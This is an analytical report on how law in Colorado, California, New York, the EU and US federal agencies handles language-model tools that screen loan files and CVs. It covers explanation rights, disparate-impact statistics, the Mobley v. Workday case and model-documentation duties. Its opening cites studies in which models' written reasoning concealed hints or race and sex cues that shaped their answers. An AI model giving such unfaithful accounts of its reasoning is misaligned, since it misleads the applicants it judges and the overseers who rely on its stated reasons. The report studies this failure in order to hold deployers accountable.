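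Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

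Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a similar problem in a setting closer to the employer's product. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they had models screen CVs that differed only in cues to the candidate's race or sex. When they added realistic details about the company and told the models to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had influenced the decisions.

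Both experiments used models that are now old, and exam questions with planted hints differ greatly from loan files. Newer models' stated reasons may be more faithful, but a lender cannot assume so, because an unfaithful reason can sound as plausible as a faithful one.

### Testing the reason, or moving the decision

A bank could test a stated reason by changing the borrower's file and running the product again. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, the bank might run each version of the file 20 times. The original file might get 18 recommendations to refuse, and a version with his debts halved might get 17. If the bank then restores the debts and adds four years of on-time payments to the first page, it might get only 3 refusals. The added payments changed the result far more than halving the debts did, so the bank should give the gap in his credit history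 as the reason.

This method has two drawbacks. The first is cost, since testing six factors 20 times each, plus the original 20 runs, takes 140 runs for every refusal, or $14 at ten cents a run. The second is that factors can mask each other. If high debts and a short history would each be enough to lead to a refusal, changing either one alone has no effect, so neither appears to have mattered. The bank would also have to change them together, which takes more runs.

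A simpler solution is to use the language model only to extract the applicant's income, debts and payment history. A scorecard would then make the recommendation from those figures and supply the reasons for it. The model could still skip a page, but the error would show up as a wrong entry that somebody can check. The bank could go beyond the legal minimum and print the entries in the notice, so that a borrower who saw "no payments recorded, 2019–2023" would know what to dispute. The recommendation would no longer reflect anything in the file that the scorecard has no column for, but the bank would also find those influences the hardest to explain to an applicant, so I would choose the scorecard.

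### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on May 14, 2026, extends a duty of this kind beyond credit. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027 in employment, lending, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce outputs such as scores, rankings and recommendations, if the output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

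The employer's ranking qualifies because it determines which applications the recruiter opens, and the bank's product does because it recommends a decision. But the act leaves out tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. If the bank switched off the recommendation and kept the summary, it could argue that the act no longer applied. The loan officer would still read that there were no entries between 2019 and 2023, and would probably still refuse.

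Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it. It must also explain how to get more information, including the tool's name, its developer and the sources of the personal data. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data, and can ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

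The right to correction is poorly suited to the job applicant who had a page of her CV skipped. It covers false facts about a person but not opinions, predictions or scores, and her CV was accurate. Human review would help her more. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the tool's output. Anyone who read the whole CV would find the missing job. The main problem is timing, because an employer that waits 30 days to send the notice may already have filled the vacancy.

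The act itself doesn't explicitly require reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) added that requirement in August. Deployers would have to give the principal reasons, and would be in breach if they couldn't explain them accurately. A bank that copied an unfaithful reason into its notice would therefore break the rule. If information was missing, the deployer would also have to say so and state what it needed. The job applicant, for example, might be told that her employment history looked incomplete.

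The draft still accepted reasons with fairly little detail, such as "credit score and length of employment". Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment Kerry Thornhill filed with the state in October, argues that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can usefully object to it. That seems right, since "length of employment" would not tell the applicant which job the model had missed.

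### Who has to prove that a tool mattered

The attorney general adopted final rules on November 19, after revising the draft in October. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) says the rules presume that a rank, score or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or while deciding. An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker consulted other material, had enough time to weigh it and was free to overrule the tool.

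Businesses had objected to the October draft's version of this presumption, which applied when the output was consistent with the decision. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that it confused correlation with causation. It would apply even if a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool, so employers would have less reason to pay for human review.

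As Crenshaw says, agreement with a recommendation does not prove that it influenced the decision. But only the employer or lender has the evidence that would show whether it did, and a rejected applicant has no way to get it. If a loan officer read each file before seeing the recommendation, and sometimes disagreed with it, the lender could use the record of those decisions to rebut the presumption of influence. That presumption would be correct for an officer who accepted 998 of the last 1,000 recommendations in ten seconds each, and his record would not rebut it.

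Crenshaw also objected to letting people obtain their own scores and ranks, because a fraudster could use them to work out how a model operates. That risk is real for fraud and credit models, but it is less clear what a job applicant could exploit by learning that she ranked 212th out of 400.

### What Colorado gave up

SB 26-189 replaced the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which never took effect. The 2024 act required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and carry out annual impact assessments. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) lists all three among the duties the legislature dropped. It treats human review as a new right, but the 2024 act already provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible. That act also required a statement of the principal reasons,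 which now depends on the rules.

The main argument for the change is cost. When Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act, he warned that it created a "complex compliance regime", and critics expected it to burden small firms most. A small employer that buys a ranking product has little ability to assess a language model for discrimination, and might have paid a consultant for a document nobody read. It can, however, send a notice and have someone reread a CV. The Trump administration objected for a different reason, arguing that such state laws impose race- and sex-conscious mandates on AI developers.

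The argument against replacing the 2024 act is that individual notices cannot replace a duty to look for patterns, such as a ranking that fails more often on translated CVs. Only the employer has the full record, and the new act doesn't specifically require it to look. State discrimination law still applies, and the act confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under it, but someone first has to suspect discrimination. The job applicant will learn that a tool ranked her, which is a gain over federal law, but she would have learned that under the 2024 act too, so for her the replacement is mostly a loss.

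Enforcement may also be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give firms 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The legislature budgeted for 0.4 of an additional full-time post.

### The xAI lawsuit

xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 act, and the federal government moved to join the case. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, dates the court order that halted enforcement to April 27. The attorney general had agreed to the pause.

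The order also covers the replacement act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the attorney general may not act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. Unless that changes, the act will bind lenders and employers from January, but the attorney general will not be able to penalise them for breaking it.

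### California's narrower trigger

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's privacy law, take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states. California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, and only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

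The ranking product would probably be covered, because nobody looks at the 370 applications below the cut-off. A loan officer who approves recommendations without opening the files would also fail the test. But the borrower may gain little, because the privacy law exempts much of the personal data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law.

A person the rules do cover gets more than she would in Colorado. She receives a notice before the business uses the technology, and can later find out how it processed her information and what output it produced. The business must also let her opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. That last requirement does not apply to a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer would no doubt say its ranking meets these conditions.

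### The EU's rights to an explanation

In the EU, the main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated scores but left lending decisions to banks. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company can therefore fall under the rule even if another firm formally makes the decision. The bank's loan officer, who nearly always follows the recommendation, looks much like the banks in that case.

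In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the bank's test of altering the borrower's file and running the product again, which a lender could do without understanding how the model works internally. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

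Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person adversely and significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system the further right to obtain a clear explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies where other EU law does not already provide it. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right would help the job applicant if a recruiter had glanced at her CV before rejecting her. She has to request the explanation, but she should know that a system was used, because the Act also requires deployers to inform people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

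## How hiring tools are tested for discrimination and who answers for them

The applicant who ranked 212th could learn from an explanation that the model had missed one of her jobs, but finding out whether it misses jobs more often in translated CVs would require a count of who applied and who got through. US employment law has relied on such counts since the 1970s to detect disparate impact, the disproportionate harm that a seemingly neutral practice does to one group. The main federal statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Applicants who bring a disparate-impact claim need not prove that the employer intended to discriminate.

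### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the employer selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women for interview. The rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70.

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) is generally a sign of adverse impact. The employer in the example would have reached 0.80 by selecting six more women.

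A gap of this size can also arise by chance, so statisticians compare it with the variation they would expect if sex made no difference. Overall, the employer selected 25.5% of the 400 applicants, which gives

z = (0.30 − 0.21) ÷ √(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.06.

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z exceeds 1.96, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 5% of the time. This gap is just above the threshold, and would not have been significant if the employer had selected 59 men instead of 60.

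The ratio and the significance test can also point in different directions.

| Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 men, 200 women | 60 and 42 | 0.70 | 2.06 |
| 300 with ordinary CVs, 100 with translated CVs | 27 and 3 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| 20,000 men, 20,000 women | 6,000 and 5,700 | 0.95 | 3.30 |

The second row is the employer whose recruiter opens only 30 applications. Its ratio is far below 0.70, but the evidence against chance is slightly weaker because so few people got through. The large employer in the third row passes the four-fifths rule easily, but chance is a very poor explanation for its gap. If women had got interviews at the men's rate, 300 more of them would have been interviewed.

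Neither figure proves unlawful discrimination, because the gap may have another cause, such as fewer of the women having a licence that the job requires. A good ratio doesn't clear an employer either. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) cites *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court held that applicants can challenge a discriminatory stage of a selection process even if the final results are balanced. An employer whose ranking screens out women therefore cannot excuse it by favouring the remaining women at interview.

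### How an employer can defend a gap

Once applicants show that a particular practice causes a disparity, the employer can defend it as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men and is unlawful unless the job calls for it. If the employer proves this defense, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally good practice that causes less disparity.

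To defend a CV ranking, an employer would need evidence that higher-ranked people do the job better. It could compare the ranks of the people it hired with their later performance, or show that the ranking criteria reflect the main tasks of the job. Employment specialists call this validation. Banks use the same term, but in hiring it means showing that a score relates to the job. Comparing ranks with performance has the same weakness as a bank's repayment data, because the employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

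The employer could probably defend preferring relevant experience, but it would struggle to defend a product that failed to read about that experience. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, reduces the law's test for any screening device to one question: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A ranking fails that test if it depends on which pages the model happened to read.

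### Why a bias benchmark cannot produce an impact ratio

NIST's Generative AI Profile recommends comparing outcomes between groups, and its demographic parity metric uses the same selection rates as the impact ratio. It also suggests public bias benchmarks, which a provider can run before it has any customers. In one of these, BBQ, a model reads short scenarios about people such as an old man and a young man, then answers questions such as which of them is forgetful. If the scenario contains no evidence either way, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and the benchmark counts how often the model picks the stereotyped answer. Another, Winogender, tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype.

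A poor score on such a benchmark is a useful warning. But a benchmark has no applicant pool, no cut-off and no job requirement, so it cannot be used to calculate an impact ratio or judge whether a disparity is justified.

The cut-off alone can decide whether a tool passes the four-fifths rule. Suppose a model's scores for men and women follow bell curves of the same width, and the average woman scores a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the average man. If the employer sets the cut-off so that half the men pass, 42% of the women pass, and the ratio of 0.84 satisfies the rule. If only 6.7% of the men pass, 4.5% of the women do, and the ratio of 0.67 violates it. The model and its bias are the same in both cases, and the provider does not control the cut-off.

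The vendor of a tool that scores applicants for one kind of job can at least collect realistic applications for that job, but the provider of a general-purpose model would have to guess which jobs its customers will be filling, who will apply and what instructions the customers will write.

### Experiments with language models that screen CVs

Researchers have come closer to real hiring by giving models CVs that differ only in a name or another cue to identity. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that rate how closely a CV matches a job description, using more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. The models favoured names associated with white people by a statistically significant margin in 85.1% of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11.1%. These percentages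 don't measure how large the advantage was, or how often a Black applicant would lose an interview.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect more directly in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but Black men lower scores. At one plausible cut-off score, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

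A 3-point gap is small for a lenient employer but matters more for a selective one. If 50% of one group gets through, 47% of the other does, for a ratio of 0.94. If only 10% of the first group gets through, 7% of the other does, and the ratio is 0.70.

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), Rozado asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 70 occupations. He swapped the names between the CVs so that differences in qualifications would cancel out. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They also tended to prefer whichever candidate the prompt listed first, which a product maker can counter by varying the order. When the models rated each CV separately, the difference between men and women was negligible. How a product presents candidates to a model can therefore matter as much as which model it uses.

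In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 real job advertisements and asked whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, whereas the models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured women.

None of these models is current, so the figures are weak evidence about a product on sale in December 2026. But the disagreement among the results suggests that nobody can infer the direction of a product's bias from experiments on a different model, job or prompt, so an employer has to test the product it uses.

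Even that test could miss the job applicant's problem. If the ranking product skips pages in translated CVs regardless of the applicant's name, changing the names won't change the ranking, and the product will appear fair. The employer's own records of which applicants got through would show the gap.

### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must also notify applicants in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

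The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the product, although the figure might encourage applicants to sue under other laws. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability.

For tools that give scores, the city's method compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, whatever cut-off the employer uses. In the bell-curve example, about 54% of men and 46% of women would score above the median, so the audit would report a ratio of 0.85. If a recruiter interviewed only the highest scorers, the true ratio could still be 0.67. An independent, correctly calculated audit can therefore miss the disparity that applicants experience.

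The law covers a tool only if its output replaces or overrules human judgment or carries more weight than any other criterion, and employers decide whether their tools meet that test. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Many of the others may not have used a covered tool, but an outsider can't tell them from employers that broke the law. Employers with poor ratios also have a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

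Enforcement has been weak too. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Illinois, California and the EU

Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for such a group, and must tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The amendment doesn't require an audit, but an employer that never compares outcomes between groups may not discover that it is breaking the law.

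California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, do not require bias testing but give employers a reason to do it. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested its system for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they showed and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. Under these rules, the employer with 100 translated CVs would do better if it had found the gap and fixed the product than if it had never looked, and worst if it had found the gap and kept using the product unchanged. Colorado will require notices to individuals from January 2027, but these notices will not require any comparison between groups.

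From December 2027, under the postponed timetable, most of the EU AI Act's duties for hiring systems will fall on the product maker. The maker must train and test the system on suitable, representative data, check that data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Under strict conditions, it may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose. It must also declare that the system complies with the Act, but it can assess a hiring system's compliance itself.

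The employer must follow the system's instructions for use, monitor how it works and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act sets no impact ratio, so EU discrimination law still determines whether a disparity is unlawful. That law also allows an employer to justify a neutral practice that disadvantages one group. A product maker could meet the Act's data requirements and still sell a ranking tool that produces an unlawful result when a particular employer applies its own cut-off.

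### The federal retreat from disparate impact

US federal agencies have moved away from comparing outcomes. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025, and in April an executive order directed agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the EEOC that its reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional.

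According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, employers need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce it. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the department's legal opinion calls the guidelines' validation process "incomprehensible".

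The government's main objection is that fear of liability pushes employers to select people by race or sex. An employer that cares only about the four-fifths rule could reach 0.80 by picking six more women regardless of their qualifications. Title VII already forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex, but an employer might do so quietly. The objection is much weaker when the disparity comes from a fault in the product, because making the software read every page doesn't require knowing anyone's race or sex.

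The job applicant might even satisfy the Justice Department's stricter test. A version of the product that read every page would be at least as useful to the employer and would reject fewer people with translated CVs. But she would struggle to find out that pages were missing and to prove that this caused the gap, because the employer and the product maker hold the evidence.

Former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, published a rebuttal in July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their argument that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination and that the opinion relies heavily on a Supreme Court concurrence that no other justice joined. They also object that the opinion's presumption of job-relatedness for selection procedures would let employers use AI tools that nobody has properly validated.

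The opinion does not change Title VII. It binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and private plaintiffs can still sue. In June, a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* noted that the Uniform Guidelines had not been rescinded and that courts still cited them. States can also enforce their own laws. New York and New Jersey have acted on disparate impact while federal agencies withdraw, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

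The guidelines may not last much longer. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the guidelines from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review, but the agency does not appear to have issued the rule by early December. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own rules in July, according to NT Lakis. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

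Rescinding the guidelines would remove a common method that employers, applicants and courts have used for decades. It would not remove a binding duty to validate hiring tools, because the EEOC can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The agency's separate proposal to drop the guidelines' record-keeping requirements, listed in Constangy's *The Big Ten*, could do more damage, since nobody can calculate an impact ratio without knowing who applied. California employers would still have to keep records under state law.

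Employers now face an awkward choice about whether to keep testing their hiring tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Test results could become evidence against them, and federal officials might regard some responses to those results as discrimination. But an employer that stopped testing would still be exposed to private lawsuits and state enforcement, and wouldn't know how its tools behave. Continued testing seems safer for an employer that can correct faults without treating anyone differently by group.

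### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US case on AI hiring tools is against a software company, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of that employer, and federal laws against age and disability discrimination use similar language. Mobley argues that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday and so made it their agent. The EEOC supported him in April 2024, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

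Judge Rita Lin let the theory proceed that July. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decisionmaking process" because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, where the software only carries out the employer's decision. She dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue.

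Workday argued that treating it as an agent would make the law's separate category of "employment agency" redundant. The judge disagreed, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, because the two categories cover different conduct. An employment agency is liable when it discriminates by failing to refer people to employers, while an agent can be liable for discriminating in functions that normally belong to the employer, such as rejecting applicants.

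In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. That July she extended the collective to cover features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired. Recruiters review the recommendations these features make. The two rulings determined who could join the case and did not establish that any of the software discriminated.

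Workday has also argued that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have agreed, HR Dive reports, but neither decision binds the California court. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the lawyer Heather Bussing concluded that the judge's order of March 6, 2026, had changed little, though some commentators had treated it as significant. Later that month, Workday asked for permission to appeal the age question immediately.

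In its latest ruling, on June 22, 2026, the court rejected most of Workday's new challenges, according to FMG Law. The company still faces claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). At a hearing earlier that month, the judge called Workday's argument against applying California law "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). The law firm Duane Morris describes the ruling as mainly procedural and not a final decision on the merits. The court has yet to decide whether Workday was in fact an agent, or whether its tools had an unlawful effect.

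### Whether the agent theory could reach the model's provider

In Chang's view, whether a vendor is an agent depends on how much its output influences the decision. If recruiters can ignore a recommendation but almost never do, the vendor should be treated as if it had made the decision. By that test, the maker of the ranking product would probably be an agent, since its output determines which 30 applications the recruiter opens.

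Chang argues that a vendor can be an employer's agent even if the employer cannot inspect or direct the vendor's proprietary model. In Chang's view, the employer needs only the right to control the work, which it keeps if it can change the settings, overrule a result or end the contract. Companies already accept that a recruiter can be their agent while using her own professional judgment. The comparison with a recruiter is reasonable for a vendor that agreed to screen applicants, though a court could still treat some vendors as suppliers of a tool.

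The argument is much weaker against the provider of the underlying model. Under the common-law definition Chang uses, both sides must consent to the relationship, and the agent must act on the employer's behalf. Chang concludes that a company that publishes a model's weights is not an agent of an employer that runs the model itself. The essay does not discuss a provider that sells a product maker access to its model. That provider is more closely involved than a publisher of free weights, because it has a contract and can cut off the service. But it has agreed to supply text to the product maker, not to choose staff for an employer it may not know about.

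A plaintiff could argue that the product maker appointed the provider as a subagent to do part of the job the employer had delegated. The wording of California's regulations supports this argument better than Title VII's does, because it defines an agent as anyone who acts for an employer "directly or indirectly" to exercise a function the employer traditionally exercised, including through an automated system. A court might still require the provider to have taken on some part of the hiring, since otherwise every supplier of computing power to a recruitment company could become an agent. The plaintiff's case would be stronger if the provider had fine-tuned the model to rank applicants or helped the product maker design the ranking. A provider that sold its own hiring product directly to employers would be in much the same position as Workday.

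The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, took another route against a vendor, relying partly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Chang thinks an agency claim was less attractive because Eightfold recommends candidates to human recruiters. If the plaintiffs succeed, rejected applicants could gain a way to see and dispute the information behind a vendor's recommendation, even without statistics on the other applicants.

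Chang expects vendors and employers to divide the cost of liability by contract, as staffing agencies and their clients already do. Workday has more than 10,000 large customers, and it has lawyers to negotiate with them. A small product maker that buys access to a model on standard terms has much less bargaining power. If the model's tendency to skip pages led to an unlawful disparity, the product maker and the employer could both be liable. The provider would probably owe the rejected applicants nothing under the agent theory, even though it may be the only company able to fix the model.

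## What model providers tell the firms that build on them

A product maker that may be sued over pages the model skipped would want to know about the problem before it sells anything. The provider may already know from its own tests that the model skips pages in one long document in 500. The hospital, bank or employer using the product will learn this only if the provider tells the product maker and the product maker passes it on. Either firm may have no clear duty to disclose the finding and a commercial reason to withhold it.

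### What testing can and cannot replace

These firms can find out some of what they need themselves, including how well their product does its job. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks benchmark results for a model alone are unlikely to establish the competency of a medical device built on it. The same goes for products used in lending and hiring, so a provider's test results are what these firms can most easily do without.

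Information about known failures is harder to replace with testing, because a tester who doesn't know where to look may need a very large sample. If the bank tries the product on 100 randomly chosen loan files, its chance of seeing a skipped page is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. Suppose the provider knows that every skip occurs in scanned documents with tables, which make up 4% of the files. The model skips a page in one out of 20 of these documents. If the provider told the bank where the skips occur, the bank could test 100 such documents and have a more than 99% chance of exposing the fault. It would need about 2,600 random files to do as well.

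Information about training data has a narrower use. The maker of the CV ranking would like to know how much text in the applicants' own languages the model was trained on, but running translated CVs through its product would give it better evidence than any description of the data. Product makers do depend on the provider to learn whether published test cases were in the training data, because only the provider can search it.

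Version history matters most when someone disputes a decision. If a borrower complains in June about a loan refused in March, the bank needs to know which version of the model read his file, because the current version may give a different answer. The bank could detect a change in the model's behaviour by rerunning old tests, but it could not tell which version was in use on a particular day unless the provider identified its versions and the product maker kept a record.

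The bank also needs to know what happens to the tax returns and account statements it sends. The provider may store them, let its staff read them, pass them to a subcontractor or train later models on them. The bank can't find this out by testing the product's answers, so it has to rely on contract terms and outside audits.

The hospital also has to worry that a provider's own restrictions can affect a medical product. The law firm Hall Render notes that a model bought from another company may influence when a device refuses to answer, what content it allows and how it formats its output. The health company can test how the chatbot responds to questions about chest pain, but it may not think to test a question about an overdose of heart medicine, which a filter meant to prevent self-harm could block.

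### Article 53 and the documentation form

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep two sets of documents. The first describes how the provider trained and tested the model, includes the evaluation results, and goes to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities only on request. The second is for firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. The European Commission says these firms need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act.

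*Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set. These include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system that suit it, the provider's acceptable use policy, the release date and how the model works with other software. The annex also requires the maximum size of the model's inputs and the type and origin of the training data.

The transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice combines both lists in a single document, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or product makers. Providers that use the form should give product makers the items marked for them without waiting for a request.

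| Information | Can a deployer find it by testing? | What the form gives product makers | What it reserves for authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data coverage | Only indirectly, from the product's results | Broad types of source, how the provider processed the data | Subjects, countries and languages covered; steps taken against bias |
| Known failures | Only if they are common or the tester knows where to look | No box | No box |
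| Version history | It can notice a change but not identify the version | Model name, release date, any earlier models it derives from | Evidence that the model is authentic |
| Test results for the task | Yes, and it should | No box | No box, though Article 53 requires general evaluation results in the technical documentation |
| Security and handling of customers' data | No | Whether user data was among the training sources | No box |
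| Maximum input size | Roughly | Yes | Nothing further |

If the health company knew the model's maximum input size, it could rule out one cause of the skipped page. When a patient's record exceeds that limit, part of it has to be left out, and the company can avoid this by splitting the record. It would still need to know whether the model skips pages in records that fit.

The form gives little detail to anyone with a particular use in mind, and the makers of the chatbot, the loan product and the CV ranking would all receive the same answers. It recommends that providers describe a model's intended uses in 200 words, and its examples include translation, programming help and customer support. Providers can list the uses they restrict instead. For the origin of training data, they tick boxes such as "web crawling".

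Providers describe any methods they used to address identifiable biases in the training data, but under the form, only authorities receive this description. A national authority can ask for it through the AI Office, in particular when checking a high-risk system that one company built on another's model. An official who inspected the CV ranking could therefore learn what the provider had done about bias, while the company that built the ranking could not, even though that company has to find and correct bias in the product.

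Trade secrets explain some of this. Under Article 53, the duty to inform product makers does not override the protection of intellectual property and confidential business information. The Act requires officials who receive the form to keep it confidential, whereas a product maker might be a competitor. Providers therefore have a fair reason to withhold the composition of the training data, which a rival could copy. That reason is weak for a known failure, because a rival gains little from learning that someone else's model skips pages, and the provider is more likely to fear that customers will find out.

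But the duty goes beyond the form. The law firm Steptoe (2024) explains that the documents must contain the items in Annex XII and also give product makers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A measured rate of skipped pages is surely a limitation. Providers that sign the code also undertake to answer requests for further information that a product maker needs for that understanding, normally within 14 days. So a product maker that asked whether the model skips pages in long documents would have a strong claim to an answer, but it would have to think of the question itself.

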